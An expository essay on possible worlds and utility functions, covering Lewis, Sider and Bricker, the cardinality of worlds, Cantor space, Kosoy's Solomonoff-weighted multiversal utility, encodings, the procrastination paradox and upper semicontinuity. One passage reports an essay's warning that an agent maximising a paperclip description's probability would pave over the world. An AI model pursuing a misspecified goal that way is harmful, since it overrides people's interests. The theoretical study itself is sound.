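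The philosophers Robert Adams and Alvin Plantinga represented possible worlds as maximal consistent sets of propositions. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, though there may be propositions that no sentence of any language expresses. A proposition is true in a world if it belongs to that world's set. In the earlier example, four worlds differ only in whether it rains and whether the agent presses a button. If we count propositions that are true in the same worlds as one, there are 16 propositions about these worlds, and each world corresponds to the set of eight that are true in it.

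Bricker's theory requires that for any two worlds, some proposition is true in one and false in the other. Sets of propositions therefore make every distinction between worlds that a utility function could need. But defining worlds as these sets is circular if propositions are themselves defined in terms of worlds, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, which treats a proposition as a function from worlds to truth values. Bricker tentatively concludes that both worlds and propositions are basic. Jeffrey's decision theory assigns utilities to propositions and does not need worlds.

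### Lewis's concrete worlds

Lewis rejected all these substitutes. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he argued that other possible worlds are universes like ours, with no spatial, temporal or causal connection to it. On his view, if a donkey could talk, some universe contains a real talking donkey. People there call their own universe "actual", as we do ours, because "actual" refers to the speaker's universe just as "here" refers to the speaker's location. His main argument was that possible worlds are so useful in philosophy that we have reason to believe in them, much as physicists have reason to believe in particles they cannot observe.

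Lewis called the substitutes "ersatz" worlds and objected that they presuppose the idea of possibility, which he wanted worlds to explain. A novel, for example, has to be a consistent set of sentences, which means that the sentences could all be true together. In *The Ersatz Pluriverse* (2002), Sider accepts this limitation and takes possibility as given. He uses it to explain talk of worlds, which can express more than the words "possibly" and "necessarily" can. Bricker suggests that a defender of novels could base consistency on what speakers judge possible, and settle by convention any question those judgements leave open.

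This dispute makes little difference to a utility function, which requires a list of worlds but no explanation of why each one is on it. If the list mistakenly includes a description of a married bachelor, the agent can give that description probability zero.

Lewis's other objection concerns properties that nothing in our world has. Sider imagines two fundamental kinds of matter, A and B. In one possible world, A-matter attracts all charged things and B-matter repels them. In another, the two kinds swap roles. Neither kind exists in our world, so our language has no names for them. We can say only that there are two unfamiliar kinds of matter, one of which attracts charged things while the other repels them. This is true in both worlds, so they get the same set of sentences.

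Some philosophers reply that a property could not have played a different role in the laws of nature, so the swap is impossible. Sider does not want a theory of worlds to depend on that claim, so he replaces the separate descriptions of worlds with one enormous sentence about all of them. Part of it reads roughly, "There are worlds w₁ and w₂ and properties P and Q such that P attracts and Q repels in w₁, while Q attracts and P repels in w₂." Because the phrase introducing P and Q comes before the descriptions of both worlds, the same P and Q can appear in each. A claim about worlds then counts as true if this sentence logically implies it.

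Sider's sentence does not supply a separate object for each world, which seems awkward if we want to assign utilities to worlds. But he also gives an equivalent version that uses mathematical models. Each model contains a set whose members play the role of worlds. These members can be numbers, people or fish, as long as the model as a whole represents the facts about possibility correctly. A utility function can assign numbers to these members.

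Bricker thinks that no set of sentences in a language people actually use can represent every possibility, because what is possible goes beyond what is actual "not in number, but in kind". He may be right, but we could not use the lost distinctions to state a preference. For example, if two worlds differ by a swap of A-matter and B-matter, we can describe that difference but cannot say which world should get the higher utility.

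### Counting the worlds

The number of worlds matters more, because it determines whether a given kind of object can encode them all. If space-time is divided into separate cells, each full or empty, and every cell has four whole-number coordinates, we can put all the cells in one list. The list starts with the cell at the origin, then the 80 other cells whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1, then the 544 further cells whose coordinates all lie between −2 and 2, and so on. Writing 1 for each full cell and 0 for each empty one turns a world into an infinite binary sequence, and every such sequence describes a world, so there are exactly as many worlds as infinite binary sequences. Mathematicians call this number the continuum, or c, and it is also the number of points on a line.

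We can show that c is larger than the number of cells with an argument from the mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose we pair each member x of a set with a subset S(x) of that set. Let D be the subset of all members x that do not belong to S(x). If D were S(d) for some member d, then d would belong to D exactly if it did not belong to D, which is impossible. So any such pairing leaves out a subset, and every set has more subsets than members. A world on the grid is a subset of the cells, namely the full ones, so there are more worlds than cells.

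If space-time is continuous, it has c points. If matter can occupy any set of those points, however scattered, there are 2ᶜ possible arrangements, one for each subset. By Cantor's theorem, 2ᶜ is larger than c, which is the number of infinite binary sequences, so binary sequences cannot encode all these arrangements.

Bricker adapts an argument of Lewis's to show that treating arrangements of the same shape and size as one world does not reduce the number of worlds. He considers a solid cube from which any set of points may be missing, which gives 2ᶜ possible arrangements. Some philosophers would say that a universe with only the left half of the cube is the same world as a universe with only the right half. There are only c ways to shift, rotate and reflect a shape, so at most c arrangements can count as the same world. Fewer than 2ᶜ worlds, each covering at most c arrangements, would cover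 fewer than 2ᶜ arrangements in total, so there must still be 2ᶜ worlds.

This result rules out Jeffrey's novels as a complete list of worlds. The sentences of an ordinary language are finite strings of letters, so we can number them and represent each novel as a binary sequence that records which sentences it contains. So there are at most c novels.

Bricker's remedy is to allow infinitely long sentences, which he constructs from ordinary ones with set theory. An infinite sentence can pick out the square root of 2 as the smallest number greater than 1, 1.4, 1.41 and so on. The same method works for every real number, so a long enough sentence can give the coordinates of every occupied point. This produces a different novel for each of Bricker's cube worlds. The method is enough for every world if worlds differ only in how at most c properties are spread over at most c points and the language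 can express those properties.

The count falls again if we describe the contents of space-time with a continuous field, which gives each point a number, such as a temperature, that varies without jumps. The rational points, whose coordinates are all fractions, are countable, and every other point is the limit of a sequence of them. Because the field is continuous, its value at the limit is the limit of its values along the sequence. Two continuous fields that agree at all rational points therefore agree everywhere.

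We can encode the whole field as one binary sequence. We write the value at each rational point as an infinite row of binary digits, and put the rows one below another. We then take the first digit of the first row, then the second digit of the first row and the first of the second, and continue along the diagonals. The resulting sequence contains every digit of every row, so there are at most c continuous fields. There are also at least c, since each real number gives a constant field.

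Continuity excludes sharp edges, such as those of a solid cube in empty space. Allowing them still gives only c arrangements if matter always fills an open set, such as a cube without its surface. Every open set is a union of balls with rational radii and centres with rational coordinates. There are only countably many such balls, so we can describe an open set with a binary sequence that records which of them lie inside it.

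On the larger domain of 2ᶜ arrangements, even a simple preference can fail to give every world a utility. Suppose an agent wants as much matter as possible, measured by volume. Under the usual axioms of set theory, some sets of points are so scattered that their volume is undefined. If matter can occupy any set of points, worlds where it occupies one of these sets have no utility. The volume is always defined if matter fills an open set, although it can be infinite.

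### Is there a set of all worlds?

In ordinary mathematics, the domain of a utility function is a set, but some natural assumptions about what is possible imply that the worlds do not form a set. One is Lewis's principle of recombination, which says that any things, or duplicates of them, can exist together in some world. Applied to coins without restriction, it implies that for any number of coins, finite or infinite, some world contains that many. If the worlds formed a set, the coins in all of them together would also form a set. Let κ be the number of those coins. By Cantor's theorem, 2^κ is larger than κ, so a world with 2^κ coins would contain more coins than all the worlds together, which is impossible.

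Bricker mentions a similar argument about time. The ordinal numbers extend counting into the infinite, and there are too many of them to form a set. If for every ordinal there is a world whose moments follow one another in that order, there are also too many worlds to form a set.

Lewis avoids the argument about coins by limiting the size of space-time. He holds that things can exist together only if some possible space-time has room for them all. In ordinary three-dimensional space, there can be only countably many non-overlapping coins, because each coin has a point with rational coordinates inside it that lies in no other coin. Lewis allows larger space-times but assumes some upper limit. Sider finds this restriction unattractive because it rules out possibilities only for being large. He also notes that the problem affects everyone who wants to define functions on all worlds, whatever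 they think worlds are.

The philosopher David Kaplan found a paradox about sets of possible worlds. Take any set of worlds. It seems possible that at noon today exactly one person has exactly one thought, and that the thought is that the actual world belongs to this set. Each set requires a different world, because the thought has a different content in each case. There would then be at least as many worlds as sets of worlds, which contradicts Cantor's argument. Limiting the size of space-time does not avoid the paradox, since each world needs only one thinker. Lewis replied that most sets of worlds are too irregular to be the content of anyone's thought.

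One could instead allow proper classes, which are collections too large to be sets. A utility function could then be a proper class, but Sider points out that proper classes usually cannot be members of anything. This would be a serious obstacle for Savage's theory, in which an agent ranks acts. An act that assigns a consequence to every world would also be a proper class, so there could be no collection of acts to rank.

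It is easier to restrict the domain to worlds below some chosen size. If we admit only worlds describable by a continuous field on four-dimensional space-time, they form a set with as many members as there are real numbers. Lewis has to claim that worlds above his limit are impossible, but someone who defines a utility function can choose a limit without making that claim. The function then has no values for larger worlds, so an agent that gives any of them a positive probability needs a larger domain.

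## How do infinite binary sequences serve as a space of all possible worlds?

We can encode any world on a grid of cells, or any world described by a continuous field, as a single infinite binary sequence. The set of all such sequences is therefore a natural domain for a utility function. The set doesn't come with a definition of closeness or with probabilities, so we have to add both.

### Cantor space

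The cylinder set of a finite binary string contains every infinite sequence that begins with that string. In the button universe, the cylinder set [01] contains the histories in which the agent leaves the button alone on the first day and presses it on the second. The cylinder sets of the 2ⁿ strings of length n divide the whole space into parts that do not overlap.

Cantor space is the set of infinite binary sequences with the product topology, whose open sets are the unions of cylinder sets. If a world belongs to an open set, finitely many of its digits are enough to establish this. For example, the histories with at least one press form an open set, because a history belongs to the set once the first press occurs, whatever happens later.

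We can also define the topology with a distance. Two sequences that first disagree at place n are 2⁻ⁿ apart, so 0110… and 0101…, which first disagree at the third place, are 1/8 apart. A list of sequences converges to x if, at every place, all but finitely many of them have the same digit as x. For example, the sequences 1000…, 1100…, 1110… and so on converge to 1111….

Closeness between sequences need not match closeness between the things they encode. If a sequence gives a temperature between 0 and 1 in binary, then 1/2 is 1000…, while a temperature slightly below 1/2 begins with a 0 and a long run of 1s. The temperatures are nearly equal, but the sequences differ in the first digit. Every encoding has such breaks somewhere, because temperatures form a connected range and Cantor space splits into two open halves, [0] and [1]. Pivato and Vergopoulos's theorem about continuous acts requires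 a connected outcome space, so it does not apply when the outcomes are points of Cantor space.

Cantor space is compact, which means that whenever a collection of open sets covers the space, finitely many of them already cover it. To prove this, suppose that some collection covers the space but no finite part of it does. We split the space into the halves [0] and [1]. At least one half has no finite cover from the collection, since otherwise we could combine the covers of the two halves. We choose such a half, split it in two again, and continue. These choices define an infinite sequence x, and none of the cylinder sets we chose has a finite cover. But x belongs to some open set in the collection, and that open set contains one of these cylinder sets. That one open set is a finite cover of the cylinder set, which is a contradiction.

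Suppose finitely many digits settle a yes-or-no question in every world, though the number may vary from world to world. By compactness, one fixed number of digits then settles it in all worlds. Finitely many of the settling cylinder sets cover the space, and the length of the longest string defining them is enough for every world. "Does the agent ever press the button?" is not such a question, because no finite number of digits settles it in the history 000….

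### Averaging over all universes

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposes Cantor space as the domain for an agent that might find itself in any universe. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published the essay in 2015 under the pseudonym Squark. She starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's classification of parallel universes in *Parallel Universes* (2003), which has four levels of increasing diversity. On the first level, every possible initial condition occurs somewhere in infinite space. The fourth level is the collection of all mathematical structures.

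Kosoy finds it unclear how to define that collection, so she replaces it with the space of binary sequences, which she considers conceptually very close. One can regard the sequences as universes that all exist or as universes the agent might be in, and the calculation is the same either way.

She weights the sequences with the Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Imagine a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and toss a fair coin for each digit of its input. The machine reads digits when it needs them and prints a sequence of its own, one digit after another. The prior probability of a cylinder set [s] is the probability that the printed sequence begins with s. A given program of n digits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each program that prints a sequence adds 2⁻ⁿ to that sequence's weight. (Some programs stop printing after finitely many digits,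 which leaves a gap in the probabilities.)

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A sequence of complexity K has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the prior gives more weight to worlds with short descriptions. For example, if a ten-digit program prints zeros forever, a history that begins with a thousand zeros has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If coin tosses determined the history directly, the probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

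Let μ be the Solomonoff prior and U a bounded utility function on Cantor space. The expected utility is

E(U) = ∫ U(x) dμ(x).

If U depends only on the first n digits, this integral is a sum with one term for each of the 2ⁿ cylinder sets.

An agent still has to connect this average with its own choices. Kosoy uses updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the original prior, without discarding worlds that conflict with what it has observed. The prior is a fixed mathematical object, but some of the programs behind it simulate universes that contain the agent, and the agent cannot work out in advance everything they print. So it estimates what E(U) would be if it followed a given policy, averaging over both worlds and its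 own uncertainty about mathematics.

One can also build preferences on the same prior without evaluating worlds. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* suggests picking a finite string, such as a description of a paperclip's shape, and asking the agent to make that string more probable under the prior. This allows some preferences that no utility function on worlds can express. In the essay's example, an agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples minimises |P(A) − P(B)|, where A and B are their descriptions. If P(A) is 0.2 and P(B) is 0, the imbalance is 0.2, and it is the same with the two figures swapped. An even mixture of these cases has P(A) = P(B) = 0.1 and therefore no imbalance, whereas an expected value that was 0.2 in both cases would also be 0.2 for the mixture. However, a string carries none of the context that makes paperclips worth having. The essay warns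 that such an agent would pave over our world so that it looked like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

### An agent that wants gliders

Kosoy's main example comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Gardner (1970) described in *The Game of Life, Part I*. The game takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each full or empty. At every tick, a full cell stays full if two or three of its eight neighbours are full, and an empty cell becomes full if exactly three are. All other cells are empty at the next tick. A lone full cell vanishes at the first tick, as does a lone pair. A glider is a pattern of five full cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

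The agent lives inside the game and wants there to be gliders. A change to one cell can affect only that cell and its eight neighbours at the next tick. If the agent's influence starts at a single cell, it can therefore reach at most (2t + 1)² cells after t ticks. These growing squares together make up the agent's forward light cone, V. The agent assigns a history h of the game the utility

U(h) = Σ βᵗ · n(h, t),

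where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …, n(h, t) is the number of gliders in V at time t, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a glider that is in the cone from time 1 onwards is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. One that first appears at time 10 is worth about 3.5.

This function assumes that the universe is the Game of Life. To remove this assumption, Kosoy chooses an encoding f that pairs every history of V with exactly one binary sequence. For instance, we can list the cells tick by tick, writing 1 for each full cell and 0 for each empty one, so that the first 1 + 9 + 25 = 35 digits describe times 0 to 2. Every binary sequence describes some history, though most of these histories break the game's rules.

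The new utility function decodes the sequence x into a history h = f⁻¹(x) and assigns it the value

U(x) = Σ βᵗ · (m(h, t) − α · b(h, t)).

Here m(h, t) is the number of gliders at time t among the cells that obey the rules, b(h, t) is the number of cells in V that break the rules at that time, and α is a positive constant. A cell at the edge of the cone has neighbours outside it, and we can count the cell as obeying the rules if its state is consistent with them for some state of those neighbours. The agent now wants many cells to obey the rules and many gliders among those that do.

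The restriction to rule-abiding cells matters because random noise contains many glider shapes. A random three-by-three block of cells has the shape of a glider, in some direction and at some stage of its movement, with probability 16/512 = 1/32. If all these shapes counted and there were no penalty, noise would score about 200 with β = 0.9, far more than the 9 points for a real glider. With the restriction and the penalty, noise loses roughly 3,000α points, because about half of its cells away from the edge break the rules. U(x) is also bounded between −7,210α and 7,210, since the total would be 7,210 even if every cell in the cone counted at every time.

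A reader of the essay asked how this function could recognise a Game of Life running on someone's computer. Kosoy answers that the function only has to evaluate sequences, because the prior includes programs that extract the game. Suppose a program P prints a description of our physical universe, and a second program reads the game's cells from that description and prints them in the format that f requires. Together they form a single program, whose output is one of the sequences in the average. Computers store the cells in a regular way, so the second program is fairly short and the combined program has significant weight. *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015) explicitly sums over short translation programs.

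Another reader objected that a physical computer never runs the game perfectly, because a cosmic ray may flip a cell in its memory. The formula tolerates a few such errors. A single flipped cell at time 10 lowers the formula's value by about 0.35α, and the later cells can still follow the rules from the new state on.

One could also read gliders into a rock by matching its atoms to the cells of the game. If the match is arbitrary, the translation program needs a table about as long as the history itself. For a patternless history of a million cells, the table adds about a million digits to the program, which reduces the weight by a factor of around 2^1,000,000. The rock therefore still has some weight, but so little that the agent can ignore it in practice.

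Kosoy thinks human preferences have a similar form. In place of the Game of Life, people have a model of the world that is innate or acquired in early childhood and mostly concerns humans, their emotions and their interactions. An agent with such preferences would care about anything that a short program can translate into the model's terms, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains.

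### How much depends on the encoding?

We could have listed the cells in another order, or written 0 for a full cell and 1 for an empty one. Kosoy argues that such choices have only a marginal effect on expected utilities. If a program prints a history in encoding f, appending a translator gives a program that prints the same history in encoding g. If the translator is K digits long, the history's weight under g is at least 2⁻ᴷ times its weight under f. The same argument works in reverse, so changing the encoding alters each weight by a factor of at most about 2ᴷ.

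She compares three encodings. The first reads 1 as a full cell, and the second reads 0 as a full cell. The third makes a cell full if the number of 1s up to that point is odd. They turn the digits 0110 into three different rows of cells:

| Encoding | First cell | Second cell | Third cell | Fourth cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 means full | empty | full | full | empty |
| 0 means full | full | empty | empty | full |
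| Odd number of 1s so far means full | empty | full | empty | empty |

Suppose the agent is a pattern in the game. Each of its actions leads to a different continuation of the history, which the three encodings represent with very different digits. But the action's effect on the number of gliders is very similar in all three.

The bound of 2ᴷ can still be large, since a translator of only 20 digits allows a factor of about a million. A commenter on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* remarks on the size of the factor, and Kosoy replies that changing the universal machine introduces factors of similar size, which become negligible for agents with large amounts of evidence. This is right for prediction. If an agent starts with odds of a million to one against the correct theory, twenty observations that each favour the theory two to one bring the odds to roughly even. The commenter answers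 that the factor here applies to utilities, for which the agent gets no such evidence.

Evidence helps with worlds in which the agent would observe different things, because its action after an observation matters only in worlds where it makes that observation. But evidence cannot help with worlds that look the same to the agent up to the moment of choice. Suppose the agent can pull a left or a right lever. Among the worlds compatible with everything it has seen, those where only the left lever produces a glider have a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and those where only the right lever does have a total weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰. If the gliders are equally valuable, the agent should pull the left lever. Now take an encoding that swaps the sequences of the two groups, and suppose its translator has 15 digits. The change in weights is well within the bound, but the agent should now pull the right lever. It could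 not have learned which encoding was right from anything it observed before the choice.

The same commenter generalises this into a way to make the agent follow any simple rule that assigns a silly action to each observation. An agent with limited information can nearly always imagine infinitely many worlds in which the silly action would turn out well, so we can design an encoding that gives those worlds the heaviest sequences. The encoding's description is not much longer than the rule, and the agent will follow the rule unless it has unrealistically good information.

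Kosoy accepts that the prior over histories depends on f in this way. She argues that an equally contrived universal machine would have the same effect, and that the encoding needed to force a silly action is about as complex as the machine needed to force it. The encoding therefore adds no new kind of arbitrariness to the Solomonoff prior. But the existing arbitrariness remains. Kosoy doesn't think any version of the prior is canonical, and she regards the choice of version as up to the agent, just as much as the choice of utility function is.

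In the same discussion she considers treating only the product of weight and utility as meaningful. A world with weight 1/4 and utility 1 contributes as much to the average as one with weight 1/2 and utility 1/2, so we can redescribe any change of machine as a change in what the agent cares about. This seems the best way to understand the proposal. Someone who states a preference over all universes has to choose a machine, an encoding and a utility function, and a bad choice of any of the three can lead to bad decisions.

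Kosoy and Appel later dropped the fixed space of sequences in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their hypotheses range over pairs of a computation and a physical state, and each hypothesis can describe physical states in its own way.

### Worlds that the proposal leaves out

If matter can occupy any set of points in continuous space-time, there are more possible worlds than binary sequences. Kosoy argues that an agent can safely ignore the extra worlds. The agent's perceptions over a finite time can be written as a finite number of digits, so any effect a larger reality has on them could also be recorded in some binary sequence. The agent can still use larger structures as models to explain what it sees, without assuming that they exist at the fundamental level.

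One commenter replies that observers with infinite information are at least conceivable. A more serious difficulty is that the argument is about what an agent can perceive, whereas a utility function represents what it cares about. People care about strangers they will never meet and about events after their own deaths. Similarly, if an agent prefers one arrangement of matter to another, it still has that preference even if it can never tell the two apart. The argument therefore shows that binary sequences are enough for prediction, but whether they are enough for evaluation depends on the agent's preferences.

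Wei Dai raises a different problem, with the prior. There are only countably many programs, so almost all binary sequences are uncomputable, meaning that no program prints them. These sequences belong to Cantor space, and a utility function can assign them values, but the Solomonoff prior gives each of them probability zero. It can still give positive probability to a set of them, such as the histories that a program generates using coin tosses.

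The halting problem is the standard example of something uncomputable, because no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. Wei Dai suggests replacing the universal machine behind the prior with one that has access to such oracles, so that universes containing them get some weight. He says he doesn't know how to extend this to all mathematical structures.

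Kosoy replies that the agent is computable, so it cannot directly evaluate uncomputable hypotheses. She imagines that we find an alien artefact that we suspect is a halting oracle. We give it programs, and it outputs 1 for "stops" and 0 for "never stops". Whenever we can prove the right answer from the usual axioms of mathematics, the artefact's answer matches. She claims that the simplest explanation is that the artefact outputs the answer provable from those axioms, which requires no oracle.

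Wei Dai changes the example so that the artefact also answers promptly and reasonably where the usual axioms prove nothing. Kosoy would then conclude that it uses stronger axioms. Wei Dai points out that any such system leaves some programs undecided, while this artefact always answers. With enough tests we could rule out every simple system, and the oracle hypothesis should become more and more likely, unless we gave it probability zero at the start.

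Kosoy then states the theorem that every testable sequence is computable. A sequence x is testable if some program can read the digits of any sequence y and report a series of probabilities that tends to 1 if y is x and to 0 if it is not. She doesn't give the proof, but the theorem follows from compactness. From some stage N on, the probabilities reported for x stay above 1/2. For every other sequence, the probability falls below 1/2 at some later stage, when the program has read only finitely many digits, and this rules out a whole cylinder set. If x begins with 0, the program rules out every sequence in [1] in this way, and because [1] is compact, finitely many of the excluded cylinder sets cover it. A search will find them in finite time and establish that the first digit is 0. The same method gives each later digit in turn, so a program can print x.

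The complete list of a halting oracle's answers is uncomputable, so no program can test for it in this sense. This is a strong reason to think that a computable agent could never confirm that it had found an oracle. It does not show that oracles don't exist, or that a universe with one has no value. Kosoy thinks that only computable objects exist at the fundamental level. Wei Dai thinks she may be right, but would want much stronger arguments before building that view into a powerful AI, because the AI might be unable to reason its way out of the assumption if it were false.

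### Discounting and the far future

The glider agent weights what happens at time t by βᵗ, so it seems to care very little about the distant future. With β = 0.99, a glider at time 1,000,000 counts for about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ of a glider at time 0. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* argues that averaging over all sequences removes most of this neglect.

Suppose a program prints the history x. If we add an instruction to leave out everything before time T, the program prints a new history that begins at time T of x. The instruction takes only about K(T) extra binary digits, where K(T) is the complexity of the number T, so the new history's weight is at least about 2^−K(T) times that of x. The distant future of x is now at the beginning of the new history, where there is no discount. We can specify the number 1,000,000 in about 30 digits or fewer, so for that T the factor is at least 2⁻³⁰, or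 about one in a billion. That is still a steep discount, but it is far milder than 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵.

Starting points between 0 and T contribute as well. Up to a constant, the effective discount at time T is

D(T) = Σ 2^−K(s) · β^(T−s),

where the sum runs over all starting times s from 0 to T. Kosoy thinks that this falls more slowly than any computable discount whose total over all times is finite.

Kosoy thinks some penalty for remote places is necessary. Without one, Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by chance in a universe that lasts long enough, would dominate the average. Wei Dai agrees that there must be some penalty, but sees no reason to care as much about moments with simple numbers as this one implies. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a very short description, while a typical number of that size takes more than 330 binary digits to specify, so the moment 10¹⁰⁰ could count around 2³⁰⁰ times as much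 as a typical moment in the same era. He suggests that the prior may only set an upper limit on how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of reality.

Kosoy gives an intuition for this particular penalty by picturing reality as a universal machine that runs on random digits, where stretches of history that are easy to locate appear more often at the start of the output. Wei Dai asks why only the output should count, since a program that prints a history from time T onwards must still compute everything before T.

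Kosoy concludes that an agent with a computable utility function cannot fully cancel the advantage of simple moments by giving them lower utility, because no program can compute K(T) for every T.

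## Which utility functions does the topology of binary sequences rule out?

Any rule that gives each binary sequence a number is a function on Cantor space, whether or not it gives similar numbers to sequences that are close together. Requiring a utility function to be computable, or even just continuous, excludes some very simple preferences, such as that of the agent in the button universe, who wants the button pressed at least once and does not care when.

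### The procrastination paradox

Let h₁ be the history in which the agent presses the button on day 1 only, h₂ the one in which it presses on day 2 only, and so on:

h₁ = 1000…, h₂ = 0100…, h₃ = 0010…

Each of these histories has utility 1. They converge to 000…, because on any given day all but one of them have a 0. But 000… has utility 0, so the function is not continuous.

This causes trouble for an agent that decides afresh each day. On day 1 it loses nothing by waiting, because it can press on day 2 and still get utility 1. The same holds on every later day, but if the agent always waits, it gets 0. This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that chose a complete policy at the start would avoid it, since pressing on day 1 has higher utility than always waiting. The paradox also requires the agent to assume, whenever it waits, that it will press later.

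The name comes from work in logic. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences of theories. If each theory includes the standard axioms for whole numbers and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that whatever the next theory proves is true, then the theories have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

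Suppose a different agent is in charge of the button each day, and each one waits if it can prove that someone will press later. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press, or wait because it has proved that someone will press after that. If today's agent trusts tomorrow's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses. Each agent has proved that someone will press on some future day, which is false. The statement can be true in a nonstandard model, because there the "day" can be one of the extra numbers, which never arrives.

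In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) model a self-modifying agent that sees its future versions as an ordinary part of its environment. They show that a naive approach leads to incorrect reasoning that lets the agent put off an important task forever.

The logical version of the paradox combines a utility function under which delay does not lower utility with an unsound chain of proofs. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy attributes the paradox to a "topological pathology" in the utility function and proposes excluding every function that has it.

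### Upper semicontinuity

Kosoy's condition is that a utility function must be upper semicontinuous. Its value at a limit may never be below the limiting values along a sequence that converges to it. The value may still jump upwards at the limit, so the condition is weaker than continuity. Three aims for the agent with the button show the difference:

| Aim | Utility of hₙ | Limit of these utilities | Utility of 000… | Continuous? | Upper semicontinuous? |
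|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press at least once | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Press as soon as possible | 1/n | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Never press | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

Each of these utilities depends only on the day of the first press, so 000… is the only history we have to check. Any other history has its first press on some day n, and all histories that share its first n digits have the same utility.

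The condition allows an agent to want the button never to be pressed, but it rules out wanting the button to be pressed at some time. If the agent fails at the first aim, a finite record shows the failure, but no finite record can show that it has failed at the second.

Kosoy claims that upper semicontinuity resolves the paradox in the precise sense of Yudkowsky's note, but omits the proof as too long for the essay. For a single agent that controls every digit, a short argument is enough. Let M be the highest utility of any history, and let x be the history produced by an agent whose only rule is never to take a step that puts M out of reach. For every n, some history yₙ agrees with x on the first n days and has utility M. These histories converge to x, so by upper semicontinuity the utility of x is at least M. Steps that each keep M within reach therefore cannot add up to a loss. With the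 original button function, the same rule permits the agent to wait forever.

If an upper semicontinuous function takes only the values 0 and 1 and gives 000… the value 0, then it sets a deadline, a day after which a first press is worthless. Otherwise there would be histories with later and later first presses that all had utility 1, and these would converge to 000…, which would then have to have utility 1 as well. An agent with a deadline of day 1,000 has to press by then. The chain of proofs also ends, because the agent in charge on day 1,000 has no successor to rely on. But an agent that would be just as pleased with a first press on day 1,001 does not have this utility function.

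### Why computable functions are continuous

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses the same example in terms of computation in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). Demski calls a utility function U computable if a single program, given the digits of any world x and any positive fraction ε, prints a fraction within ε of U(x) and halts.

Every such function is continuous. When the program halts on x and prints a fraction q, it has read only finitely many digits of x, say the first n. It runs the same way on any other world y with the same first n digits, so it prints q for y too. Both U(x) and U(y) are within ε of q, so they differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, worlds that share enough initial digits with x have utilities as close as we like to U(x).

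In Demski's version of the button example, the agent gets 10 for pressing and −10 for never pressing. The obvious program searches for a 1 and prints 10 when it finds one, but on 000… it searches forever. No program can compute this utility function on every history. If a program printed −10 after reading a thousand zeros, it would also print −10 for the history whose first press comes on day 1,001, and would be wrong by 20. Adding the agent's source code to the description of the world doesn't help in general, because determining from the code whether the agent will ever press is a form of the halting problem.

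Computable functions are continuous, so they all meet Kosoy's condition, but some continuous functions are not computable. For example, number all computer programs 1, 2, 3, ... and give a history 2⁻ⁿ utility for each day n on which the agent presses the button, but only if program n eventually halts. This function is continuous, since everything after day n adds at most 2⁻ⁿ. To compute it, we would have to solve the halting problem. The history hₙ, in which the agent presses the button only on day n, has utility 2⁻ⁿ if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't, so we could determine whether program n halts from a good enough approximation to the utility of hₙ.

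A program could evaluate any continuous function if it were given a suitable infinite table. By compactness, for each ε there is a number N, the same for every world, such that the digits after the Nth change the utility by at most ε. For smaller and smaller values of ε, the table only needs to list N and an approximate utility for each of the 2ᴺ strings of length N. Such a table exists for the function about halting programs, but no program can produce it.

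Continuity limits how much an agent can care about the distant future. Suppose each digit records whether a civilisation flourishes on a given day. For any continuous utility function and any ε > 0, there is some N, possibly enormous, such that flourishing for N days and then dying out has utility within ε of that of flourishing forever.

Semicomputability is a weaker requirement than computability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call a function lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to the right value. The original button function has this property because a program can print 0 until it finds a press, and 1 from then on. A function is upper semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never rise and that converge to the right value. An example is the function that equals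 1 if the button is never pressed and 0 otherwise, since the estimate can start at 1 and drop to 0 at the first press.

As Wyeth and Hutter point out, lower semicomputability guarantees only lower semicontinuity, which allows a function to jump down at a limit but not up. By the symmetric argument, upper semicomputable functions are upper semicontinuous, so Kosoy's condition admits all of them, including many that are not computable. It admits lower semicomputable functions, which a program can approach from below, only if they are continuous.

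### Is there a best history?

Upper semicontinuity blocks the paradox and also guarantees that some world is at least as good as every other. The guarantee holds on any compact space. We first restate the condition in terms of open sets. A function U on Cantor space is upper semicontinuous exactly if, for every number c, the worlds with utility below c form an open set. If one of these sets were not open, it would contain a world x with worlds of utility c or more arbitrarily close to it. Some sequence of those worlds would converge to x with limiting utilities above U(x), which upper semicontinuity rules out. Conversely, if the sets are all open and a sequence of worlds converges to x, then for any c above U(x) the sequence eventually stays among the worlds with utility below c, so its limiting utilities cannot exceed U(x).

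Suppose U has no maximum. Then for every world x there is a better world y, and x belongs to the open set of worlds worse than y. These open sets cover the whole space. By compactness, finitely many of them cover it, say the sets of worlds worse than y₁, y₂, …, yₖ. The best of these k worlds lies in one of the k sets, so it is worse than one of the k worlds, which is a contradiction.

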